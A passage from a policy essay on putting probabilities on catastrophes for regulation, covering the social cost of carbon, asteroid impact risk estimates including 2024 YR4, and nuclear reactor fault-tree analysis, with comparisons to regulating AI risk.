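Weitzman is persuasive on this point, and it matters for AI. Jones's model gives each life a finite value, which keeps the expected loss finite, but most of that loss may still come from extinction, whose probability is among the hardest to estimate. If future generations count too, the upper limit on the loss depends on how many people the analyst assumes will live.

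Nordhaus suggests a test, which he illustrates with a building code for earthquakes. A planner might first ignore earthquakes with less than a 1% chance of happening each year, and find that buildings should stand 100 metres from the fault. She would then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance stops changing, she can safely ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, she has no stable answer. An agency could similarly recalculate the benefits of an AI rule with larger and larger catastrophes included. If its recommendation kept changing, it would have to acknowledge that the result depended on the cut-off. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to extreme events.

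### Probabilities hidden in the list of scenarios

Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities once the official has listed the scenarios. But either rule can require testing or reject it, depending on whether the list includes a missed fault or a careless rival. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while a scenario on the list can determine the decision however unlikely it is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, would consider only "realistic" threats. Sunstein notes that officials who dismiss a threat as unrealistic have already made some judgment of its probability.

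The same is true of robust decision making, where the analyst chooses the ranges for her model. Option value and risk thresholds use probabilities more explicitly, since officials need probabilities to decide how long to wait or whether a system is within its limit. Corey Dethier, who studies the methods of climate economics, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities economists should consider when they give advice.

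An official can avoid probabilities altogether only if one option does at least as well as the other in every scenario proposed, and better in at least one. Testing would meet this condition if it cost nothing and could not help a careless rival. Sunstein recognises that the case for precaution may then be trivial, since hardly anyone would oppose a free measure that might prevent a catastrophe. For any AI rule with real costs, an agency that declines to state a probability can at least publish its list of scenarios and explain what it left out.

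## From climate-sensitivity ranges to the social cost of carbon

US agencies have already turned a scientific range into a number for cost-benefit analysis of climate rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a range for climate sensitivity, the amount the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. Agencies used that range to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. An agency multiplies this figure by the tons a rule would prevent and counts the result as a benefit.

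Before 2008, U.S. agencies assigned no value to a ton of carbon dioxide, according to Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (2011). When agencies began to assign values, they chose their own. The Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide in the same rule, the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary averages of $40 and $68. In 2009 the White House convened a group of agencies to agree on common values. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton all took part in that work.

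### What the IPCC had said

In its 2007 report, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was "likely" (a probability of more than 66%) to be between 2°C and 4.5°C, with a most likely value of about 3°C, and "very likely" (more than 90%) to be above 1.5°C. It could not exclude values substantially higher than 4.5°C, although they generally fitted the observations less well.

Nobody can calculate an expected loss from that statement alone. Up to a third of the probability lies outside the range, and the IPCC did not say how much of it is above 4.5°C and how much is below 2°C. The split matters because damage grows faster than temperature. The IPCC had reviewed several published probability distributions but did not adopt one.

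### Four curves for one range

In its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon describes how it filled the gap. After consulting several lead authors of the IPCC chapter, the group took four candidate distributions and fitted each to three constraints:

1. The median is 3°C.
2. Two-thirds of the probability lies between 2°C and 4.5°C.
3. No probability lies below 0°C or above 10°C.

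The group had to interpret the IPCC's wording to get each of these. It treated the "most likely" value, 3°C, as the median, though strictly the term means the peak of a distribution. With the distribution the group eventually chose, a median of 3°C meant a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7.1°C. Putting the peak at 3°C would have raised that threshold to 8.6°C, and putting the mean there would have lowered it to 5.6°C. "Likely" means a probability of more than 66%, and the group used exactly two-thirds. The 10°C cut-off matched the scale on which the IPCC had compared earlier studies, but the IPCC's own conclusion had no upper limit.

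| | Roe–Baker | Log-normal | Gamma | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0°C | 3.0°C | 3.0°C | 3.0°C |
| Mean | 3.5°C | 3.3°C | 3.2°C | 3.1°C |
| Chance of less than 1.5°C | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Value with a 5% chance of being exceeded | 7.1°C | 6.0°C | 5.6°C | 5.2°C |

All four curves fit the constraints, but they divide the remaining third of the probability differently. Under Roe–Baker, there is about a 21% chance of more than 4.5°C and a 13% chance of less than 2°C. Under Weibull, these figures are reversed.

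The group chose Roe–Baker, partly because it was the only candidate with a basis in physics. The climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had derived it in 2007 from a simple formula:

*climate sensitivity* = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*)

Without feedbacks, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. The feedback factor, *f*, measures how much processes such as the increase in water vapour amplify that warming. If *f* is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.2 reduces the sensitivity to 2°C, while raising it by 0.2 doubles the sensitivity to 6°C. Scientists whose uncertainty about *f* is symmetric should therefore use a probability distribution for sensitivity with a long tail of high values.

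The group's other reason was that the 7.1°C in the table was close to 7.2°C, the average of the corresponding values in 21 earlier studies. It acknowledged as a drawback that the Roe–Baker curve made a sensitivity above 1.5°C almost 99% certain, a stronger claim than the IPCC had made. The group argued well for its choice, but another team could have chosen a thinner tail and still been consistent with the IPCC's range.

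### From warming to dollars

The group put the Roe–Baker curve into three economic models: DICE, which Nordhaus developed, PAGE, by Chris Hope, and FUND, by Richard Tol. They all convert emissions into warming and warming into economic damage. The calculation for one ton had four main steps:

1. Run the model on a baseline path of population, output and emissions, and record the damage in every year to 2300.
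2. Add a small amount of carbon dioxide in 2010 and run the model again.
3. Subtract the first year-by-year damages from the second.
4. Discount the differences to 2010, add them up and divide by the amount of carbon dioxide added.

The group repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of model, economic scenario and discount rate, drawing a climate sensitivity from the Roe–Baker curve each time. It considered assigning probabilities to its five scenarios for the world economy but found too little information to do so rigorously, so it weighted them equally. Greenstone and colleagues point out that this was the same as giving each scenario a probability of 0.2.

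Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates produced 45 distributions. The group averaged across models and scenarios and published four values for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

- $5, the average at a 5% discount rate
- $21, the average at 3%, which it treated as the central value
- $35, the average at 2.5%
- $65, the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent worse-than-expected damage

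The models behind the central value disagreed widely. At a 3% discount rate, PAGE averaged about $30 a ton, DICE about $28 and FUND about $6. FUND counted moderate warming as a net benefit and left out catastrophes. In PAGE, the chance of catastrophe was close to zero at 2.5°C of warming and rose with temperature. DICE used a 4% chance at 2.5°C and added the expected loss to its other damages. Nordhaus had calibrated DICE's catastrophic damages with a survey of experts he published in 1994. Experts' guesses about catastrophe were therefore already one of many inputs to the estimated benefits of US rules.

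The group's document also includes expert estimates of the chance of crossing various climate tipping points by 2100, but the group did not use them to calculate the four values. With a further 1.5°C to 3°C of warming, for example, the experts' average range for the probability of Amazon rainforest dieback was 14% to 84%. The group reported these estimates as a warning that the models might miss something, and noted that crossing a tipping point would not necessarily cause an economic catastrophe.

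### The upper tail and the discount rate

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplied the average social cost of carbon by 7.5. At a 3% rate, the 95th-percentile value was three times the average. But the 95th percentile is a single very bad result, so this comparison doesn't show how much the upper tail raised the average.

For a rough comparison of the two effects, suppose damage is proportional to the square of climate sensitivity. Under the Roe–Baker curve, sensitivities above 4.5°C would then have about a fifth of the probability but account for more than half of the expected damage. The IPCC's wording did not settle which curve to use, and replacing Roe–Baker with Weibull, which has the thinnest tail of the four, would cut expected damage by about 28%. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2.5% had a larger effect, raising the published average by 64%.

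The calculation leaves out the timing of damage. Including it would make the tail matter less, because much of the extra warming from a high sensitivity would arrive late and discounting would shrink the resulting damage. The tail would matter more if damage rose more steeply than the square. Extending the same curve from a cut-off of 10°C to 20°C would raise expected damage by almost half, and with no cut-off the total would be infinite, much as in Weitzman's theorem. The group mentioned Weitzman's work and called for more research on catastrophic damage.

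The four values could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a rule costs $300 million and prevents 10 million tons of emissions in 2010. Its climate benefit is $210 million at $21 a ton and $350 million at $35, so whether the rule passes depends on the discount rate. The group also had to decide whose losses to count, a choice that further research on climate sensitivity could not have settled. It chose worldwide damage, because carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and estimated that damage within the United States was 7% to 23% of the total. Counting only domestic damage would have cut the central value from $21 to between $1.50 and $5.

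In *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended against averaging across discount rates because the choice of rate partly reflects policy and values rather than uncertainty about facts. They also concluded that the group's thousands of estimates did not form a probability distribution that fully described the uncertainty. The $65 figure was therefore not a true 1-in-20 worst case.

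### Zero Zone and later lawsuits

Manufacturers challenged the social cost of carbon in *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016). The department had set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators and counted the value of lower carbon dioxide emissions among the benefits. According to ELAW's case summary, *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*, the department took its range of values from the interagency process.

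One objection was that the department had compared worldwide benefits with costs in the United States alone. The federal appeals court in Chicago answered that saving energy in one country has global effects, which the department could consider. It upheld the standards and the use of the social cost of carbon, concluding that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*.

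The decision supports agencies that use a disputed estimate and explain it. It does not show that the estimate was right, because the judges asked only whether the department had acted reasonably. The standards would also save refrigerator owners money on electricity, so the case was an easier test than a challenge to a rule whose benefits were all climate-related.

Challenges to the estimates themselves have failed. In October 2022 and April 2023, two federal appeals courts ruled against states that had sued over the Biden administration's estimates, because the states could not show that the estimates alone had harmed them. They would have had to wait and challenge a rule that used the estimates, as the refrigerator manufacturers had done.

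### The range changes and the curve stays

The group updated its estimates in a second *Technical Support Document* (2013) without changing the climate sensitivity distribution. Newer versions of the three models raised the central value for 2010 from $21 to $33 a ton, which the group later corrected to $31.

A few months later, the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range to 1.5°C and kept the top at 4.5°C. It gave no best estimate this time, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. Critics thought the group should respond. Michaels and Knappenberger of the Cato Institute counted at least 15 new studies since 2011 that had lowered the best estimate. The institute calculated that recent studies had an average median of about 2°C and a 95th percentile of about 3.5°C, half the corresponding Roe–Baker value.

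The group asked the National Academies whether it should fit a new curve to the IPCC's new range. The Academies advised against changing only the curve. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, which can take centuries, and damage over the next hundred years depends more on how quickly warming follows emissions. The three models also represented the speed of warming differently. Updating the curve alone might therefore not have improved the estimate much, however good the new range was.

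In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C, gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, and returned to a best estimate of 3°C. That estimate matched the group's median rather than the critics' 2°C, but the critics had been right that the upper tail was too fat. If the 10% probability outside the very likely range is split evenly between the two tails, the chance of exceeding 5°C is 5%. Under the Roe–Baker curve, there was a 5% chance of exceeding 7.1°C. Federal estimates relied on that curve until 2023, while the IPCC changed its range twice.

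### The road to $190

In *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the National Academies recommended rebuilding the estimate of the social cost of carbon in four separate modules: population and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists could then update one module without relying on the choices inside a complete economic model. The Academies also wanted to replace the equally weighted scenarios with probabilities for future economic growth, based partly on expert judgment.

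Two months later President Trump disbanded the interagency group. Agencies switched to counting only domestic damage, which cut the value for 2020 from about $50 a ton to about $7 at a 3% discount rate. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected a similar domestic-only value for methane when she overturned the repeal of a rule on gas leaks from public land. President Biden re-established the group in 2021, and it returned to its earlier method with an interim value of $51.

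EPA published its own estimates in December 2023, following much of the Academies' advice. It used a simple climate model consistent with the IPCC's 2021 findings, and economic projections that drew on a survey of ten experts on growth. For a ton emitted in 2020, it estimated a cost of $120 at a 2.5% discount rate, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%, in 2020 dollars, and treated $190 as its central value. The three sets of damage estimates it used all gave between $190 and $200 at the 2% rate.

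The estimate almost quadrupled even though the upper tail of climate sensitivity had become thinner. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022), one of the studies behind EPA's figures, reports estimates of $80 a ton at a 3% discount rate and $185 at 2%. Newer evidence on the climate, the economy and damages therefore explained the rise from $51 to $80, and the lower discount rate explained the rest. EPA had economic reasons for the lower rate, since interest rates had fallen for decades. But someone who read only the two headline figures might have thought scientists now expected almost four times as much damage.

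### Pindyck's criticism

Robert Pindyck, the economist who warned with Ian Martin against judging catastrophes one at a time, thinks such models are close to useless for policy. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he argued that they "create a perception of knowledge and precision" that is illusory. He had three main complaints. Modellers arbitrarily choose inputs, such as the discount rate, that largely determine the results. They invent their damage functions, the formulas that convert warming into lost output, with almost no theory or data. And the models provide no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to act.

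The interagency group's own document supports much of this. Modellers had calibrated the damage functions at moderate warming, about 2.5°C in DICE, and extrapolated them to much higher temperatures. Greenstone and colleagues defend the models as guidance on a complex question but admit that the results depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

Agreement among models can also be misleading. In *Climate impacts on economic growth as drivers of uncertainty*, Moyer, Woolley and colleagues (2013) observed that the three models gave a fairly narrow range of values. They then changed DICE so that warming also slowed productivity growth instead of only reducing each year's output. Even a modest slowdown raised the estimate enormously. The published range therefore excluded a possibility that could matter more than everything it included, although the paper did not show that warming slows productivity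 growth.

A common reply to Pindyck is that an agency without a number will treat carbon dioxide as harmless. Agencies did this in their totals before 2008, when the appeals court in the fuel economy case rejected the practice. Pindyck doesn't want a value of zero either. He suggested using the group's $21 as a rough starting point for a carbon tax, because he thought society should insure itself against a catastrophe even if nobody can estimate its probability well.

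He later tried to replace the models. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts for the probabilities of various economic losses from climate change, including a loss of 20% or more of world output, and for the cut in emissions that would prevent an extreme loss. He divided the value of the averted loss by the tons of emissions avoided and got $200 a ton or more. When he removed outliers and kept only the experts most confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. His method still needs probabilities, but it takes them from a survey instead of a model, which makes the role of judgment much easier to see. However, the experts disagreed widely, and confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

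Governments can also price carbon without estimating the damage it does. Since 2009, Britain has valued emissions in its policy appraisals based on the cost of meeting its climate targets. Engineers and economists understand the cost of cutting emissions better than the damage emissions do. But Parliament had to choose the targets, and that required some judgment of how dangerous warming would be.

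### Withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates, citing "a poor basis in empirical science." His order, *Unleashing American Energy*, also directed EPA to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In May, OIRA issued guidance telling agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from vehicles.

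Pindyck's criticism gives some support to the complaint about empirical science, but it does not support leaving the damage out of the total, since he thought the models might badly understate the danger. If the damage were left out, the rule in the example above that prevents 10 million tons would show a cost of $300 million and no climate benefit in dollars, although the agency could still describe the damage in words.

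In *Zero Zone*, the court held that an agency may use the social cost of carbon but did not require it to, so an agency could still withdraw the number. The agency would have to explain the change, and challengers could cite the fuel economy decision to argue that uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason.

### Who supplied the probabilities

The IPCC supplied a range for climate sensitivity, a central value and a few terms with defined probabilities. Government economists decided how much probability to put above the range, and modellers decided how much damage each degree of warming would do. The IPCC never endorsed the Roe–Baker curve, the cut-off at 10°C or any of the dollar values. This division of labour was sensible, because climate scientists have no special knowledge of discount rates, but it meant that the IPCC's authority did not extend to the parts of the calculation that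 affected the result most.

An agency that received a similar statement about AI would also have to choose the probability distribution that the panel left out. Suppose a panel judged that the probability of a catastrophe was likely between 0.1% and 5%. Spreading the weight evenly across the range gives an average of 2.55%. Spreading it evenly across orders of magnitude, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 0.5% to 5%, gives about 1.25%. The expected benefit of a rule that removed a fixed share of the risk would be about half as large under the second average. Neither average allows for the chance that the true figure lies outside the range.

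Climate regulators could also measure a rule's effect in tons of carbon dioxide, whereas nobody has found a comparable unit for AI risk. Engineers could estimate how many tons a more efficient refrigerator would save, and the social cost of carbon put a price on each ton, so no agency had to work out how much its own rule would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe.

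## Asteroid impact probabilities and planetary defense spending

Climate agencies put a price on emissions without first calculating the probability of a catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate that probability for asteroids, both for an average year and for a specific object on a specific date. Posner used their figures to argue that governments spent too little on the threat. Asteroid defense is therefore also a test of whether governments spend more once they have a good estimate.

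### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Large impacts are too rare to count directly, so astronomers estimate their frequency by multiplying the estimated number of near-Earth asteroids of each size by the chance that any one of them hits. *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), commissioned by NASA, reviews the evidence for those numbers.

Erosion has destroyed most of the Earth's craters but not the Moon's, so lunar craters show roughly how many objects of each size have come near the Earth. Telescope surveys give a more direct count but miss most small asteroids. Researchers correct for this by simulating what share of asteroids a survey would see. If it found 50 of one size and should have seen a tenth of them, there are about 500. Researchers can also use repeat sightings. If 80 of the 100 asteroids that a telescope picks up are already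 in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete. For the smallest objects, satellites and low-frequency sound detectors record explosions in the atmosphere, which suggest that the largest asteroid to hit the Earth's atmosphere in a typical year is about 4 metres wide.

Estimates from craters came out well below the others, but the team judged that one curve fitted the evidence well enough:

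*N* = 942 × *D*^(−2.354)

Here *N* is the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than *D* kilometres. When *D* increases tenfold, *N* falls by a factor of about 226. About a fifth of near-Earth asteroids have orbits that pass close enough to the Earth's to be potentially hazardous, and each of these has a chance of about 8.4 in a billion of hitting the Earth in any year.

The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report from the National Academies, gives these very approximate averages:

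| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 200 years | Explosion in the air |
| 50 metres | 2,000 years | Local damage |
| 140 metres | 30,000 years | Regional damage |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | Possible global catastrophe |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

### From frequency to expected loss

The NASA team calculated expected losses separately for each size class. For asteroids between 141 and 177 metres wide, the calculation runs as follows:

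1. There are about 8,380 potentially hazardous asteroids of this size. At 8.4 in a billion each, one hits about every 14,000 years.
2. An impact on land destroys everything within about 40 kilometres. If the world's 6 billion people were spread evenly over its surface, about 58,000 would live in that area.
3. Dividing 58,000 deaths by 14,000 years gives about 4.1 expected deaths a year.
4. Tsunamis from ocean impacts would affect another 16.8 people a year on average, for a total of 20.9.
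5. The team valued each life at $1.6 million, by scaling the US value of a statistical life down to average world income, and added $98,000 per person for economic damage. The expected loss is therefore about $35 million a year.

At the team's US values, the same loss would be about four and a half times as large.

An earlier programme was already looking for asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, so the team estimated the losses that would remain in 2008, after five more years of searching. Its central estimates, grouped by size and rounded, are:

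| Diameter | Land impacts | Tsunamis | Global effects | People affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 141 metres | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 141 to 355 metres | 12 | 88 | 0 | 99 |
| 355 to 894 metres | 6 | 52 | 0 | 59 |
| Over 894 metres | 3 | 5 | 88 | 96 |

The total is just under 300 people a year, valued at about $500 million. The team then compared 28 possible search systems. Those that could remove 90% of the risk from asteroids under a kilometre wide within 20 years would cost between $236 million and $397 million. They would have to find 90% of the potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, which the team recommended as the target. In almost every case it examined, the benefits exceeded the whole cost of the survey within the first year of operation.

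### Problems with the calculation

The team assumed that someone would deflect any asteroid found on a collision course, but it did not include the cost of doing so. The National Research Council's committee noted that a survey can only show whether an asteroid will hit. In the expected-benefit formula, the change in probability comes from the deflection. There was no direct evidence that deflection would work until September 2022, when NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour.

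The quick payback also depends on evacuation. In a spreadsheet the team published for one cheap telescope, using its lowest estimate of the hazard, about four-fifths of the first year's benefit came from spotting an asteroid days or months before impact and evacuating people. In the same spreadsheet, the team adjusted later benefits for inflation but did not discount them further, which overstates the value of benefits decades away.

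Tsunamis caused a larger error. The team counted everyone living in a flooded area as a death, although it thought perhaps only a tenth of them would die. Counting only that tenth would cut the total from just under 300 deaths a year to about 155. The National Research Council criticised the team for using different numbers of tsunami deaths in different parts of the calculation. It also reported newer evidence that asteroids between 50 and 500 metres wide might hit only a half or a third as often as the team had assumed, while explosions in the air might do more damage. With these changes, the Council's committee estimated 91 deaths a year, though it warned that the lower tsunami figure might not be justified. Three years earlier, Parson had put the figure at 1,000 to 10,000. Much of the difference arose because, by the time of the committee's estimate, astronomers had found about 85% of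 the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those was likely to hit within a century.

The expected loss was imprecise even though the probability of impact was well founded. The NASA team's estimates ranged from 81 to 1,105 deaths a year, mainly because nobody knew how much damage tsunamis would do or how large an asteroid had to be to disrupt the global climate. None of the disputed estimates changed the recommendation to search for asteroids, because the survey was so cheap. At the team's values, 91 deaths a year are worth about $155 million, so a $397 million survey that led to the removal of 90% of the risk would repay its cost in about three years.

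### 2024 YR4

Astronomers find the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth by fitting an orbit to its observed positions. Each observation has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. Astronomers simulate thousands of them up to the date of closest approach, and the share that hits is the probability of impact.

That probability often rises before it falls. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions are spread evenly along a line 1 million kilometres long that crosses the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide. The probability of impact is then 1.3%. If new observations halve the line's length and it still crosses the Earth, the probability doubles to 2.6%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer crosses the Earth, the probability drops to zero.

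Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a public example of this pattern. Astronomers discovered it in late December 2024, and its possible impact date was 22 December 2032. The dates and probabilities below come mainly from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting the Earth | Response |
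|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The network notified the UN's space office two days later |
| Early February | 2.3% | Telescopes kept tracking it, and NASA planned to measure its size with the James Webb Space Telescope |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers resumed observations after a full moon had made the sky too bright |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Observations continued |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The network kept monitoring to confirm the fall |
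| 24 February | 0.004% | The network issued an all-clear |

The network, a worldwide group of observatories and modellers, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Its first warning was for asteroid 2024 YR4, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Under the same international criteria, space agencies start planning a deflection mission at 1% if the object is wider than about 50 metres, and civil authorities start preparing at 10%. The low probability thus led to cheap measures, mostly more observation, and nobody had to commit to an expensive mission before the estimate improved.

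The 3.1% was not a mistake. If astronomers calculate such figures correctly, about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss. There was also little disagreement about the number. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the agency's own peak estimate as 2.8%, on the same day. The possible damage was less certain, because the asteroid could have been anywhere from 40 to 90 metres wide, and at the same density and speed the largest would release about 11 times as much energy as the smallest. The 2003 study estimates that an impact by an asteroid about 60 metres wide would kill 11,000 people on average, which at 3.1% gives about 340 expected deaths. That average assumes a random location and no evacuation, but authorities would have had almost eight years to move people.

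As the chance of hitting the Earth fell, the chance of hitting the Moon rose, from 0.8% in mid-February to 1.7% when NASA announced the all-clear. Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that it had reached 4.3% by June 2025. A lunar impact would not have endangered people on the Earth, but debris could have damaged satellites. The asteroid then became too faint for telescopes on the ground. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn more, but two of them got time on the Webb telescope in February 2026. Narrett, Pravec, Thomas and their colleagues report in *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* that the new observations made the prediction more than 30 times as precise. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, plus or minus 800.

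### What the Torino scale adds

Most people don't know how worried to be about a 3.1% chance of an impact. Astronomers use the Torino scale to combine an impact's probability and likely damage into a single level from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (a certain collision that would devastate the planet). Each level has standard wording on how much attention the object deserves. 2024 YR4 was at level 3, which ESA (2025) describes as a close encounter that merits attention from astronomers and the public. It dropped to level 1 when the probability fell below 1%, and then to 0. Apophis, a much larger asteroid, once reached level 4, according to WTTW (2025).

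The Torino scale adds no information about the orbit, but its levels are more stable than the probability estimates. 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 while its impact probability rose from 1.2% to 3.1%, so the official advice did not change with every night's observations. Live Science's *Just the tip of the iceberg* points out that level 3 already implied that the asteroid would probably turn out to be harmless. The levels are too coarse for a cost-benefit analysis, though, because the expected loss more than doubled without a change of level.

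### Whether the money followed

In a news release that Universe Today reprinted, NASA called the 2003 findings preliminary and said it wanted more detailed work before committing to any search beyond 2008. But in 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. The target came from the team's calculation, but Congress did not provide the money to meet it. NASA was spending about $3.5 million a year on the search in 2003, according to a news story preserved on The Mail Archive. In 2010 the National Research Council put the figure at about $4 million, and its committee concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline unless Congress paid for the work.

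The budget then grew quickly, reaching about $20 million in fiscal 2012, $40 million in 2014 and $150 million in 2019, when NASA was building DART. For fiscal 2024, NASA requested about $250 million for planetary defence, including more than $200 million for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to meet the 2005 target. In 2022, NASA set the telescope's cost at $1.2 billion, or roughly $750 million in 2003 prices, almost twice the top of the study's range. In its 2025 updates on 2024 YR4, NASA expected to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027, almost seven years after the legal deadline for completing the search. Astronomers had found fewer than half of the objects by that deadline.

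The budget increased about fivefold between 2010, when President Obama proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid, and February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. It doubled soon after the explosion. Plans for human spaceflight also contributed to the 2014 increase, so the timing can't show how much Chelyabinsk mattered by itself.

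The Chelyabinsk explosion was also weak evidence for the programme that benefited from it. The 2003 study's central estimate assigned no deaths to asteroids as small as the one that exploded there, and a survey for 140-metre objects would miss most asteroids of that size. Officials following the study's calculation would have funded the search years earlier, and one explosion that injured people would hardly have changed their view.

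The calculation and the law still helped supporters of NEO Surveyor by giving them a specific target to defend, but a sound probability can justify spending without guaranteeing it. In its fiscal 2023 budget, the White House proposed cutting the telescope's funding and delaying its launch by about two years to pay for other planetary missions, and Congress restored only part of the money.

### Conditions that AI does not meet

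As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody can yet do this for AI incidents. The extrapolation also relies on the impact rate barely changing over a human lifetime. New AI models differ from the ones that caused earlier incidents, so even a long record of incidents might not reveal a stable rate.

Specialists assessing a single asteroid share a tested theory of motion. Their estimates for 2024 YR4 differed by 0.3 percentage points, and a few nights of observation settled the question. The estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament differed roughly eightfold, and no observation can soon settle that disagreement.

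Unlike asteroids, AI developers react to rules. Engineers can also calculate how hard they must push an asteroid to make it miss Earth, and they have tested the method on a real one, but no regulator has tested an AI rule in a comparable way.

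## Accident and crisis probabilities in nuclear and bank regulation

Nuclear and bank regulators have had less evidence than astronomers. When US officials first estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown in detail, no American commercial reactor of the types they studied had melted its fuel. Bank regulators had past crises to study, but only a few in any one country. Both groups calculated probabilities anyway and used them to judge safety rules.

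### Fault trees and event trees

An engineer who has never seen a meltdown can break it down into smaller failures that she has seen. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what happens next. In an invented example, a reactor releases radioactive material in three steps:

1. A cooling pipe breaks. This happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).
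2. The emergency cooling system fails, as it does in 1 of every 100 pipe breaks, and the core melts.
3. The containment building fails, as it does in 1 of every 10 meltdowns, and radioactive material escapes.

Multiplying the probabilities gives a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years and a release once in a million.

A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, and analysts can use one to estimate the 1 in 100 for the second step. Suppose the emergency system fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 20, so both fail 1 time in 400, or 0.25%, if the failures are independent. If the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%. Engineers call a fault that disables several backups at once, such as the loss of this power supply, a common-cause failure. An analyst who forgot to include it would estimate that the release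 happens once in 4 million reactor-years instead of once in a million.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how likely a major accident was, so it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation, and it published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its document number, WASH-1400.

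The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. Most meltdowns would probably kill nobody outside the plant. To estimate the rest, the team combined possible releases with weather and population data in 140,000 different ways. The executive summary compared the results with other hazards in the United States:

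| Event | Average time between events killing 100 or more | Average time between events killing 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1 million years |

Of the last two rows, the impact frequencies are better founded because they come from counts of craters and asteroids, while the reactor figures came from long chains of estimates.

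The comparison also left out most of the harm, because it counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For an accident with a 1-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten such deaths. Elsewhere, the summary predicted that the same accident would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 in 30 years.

### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

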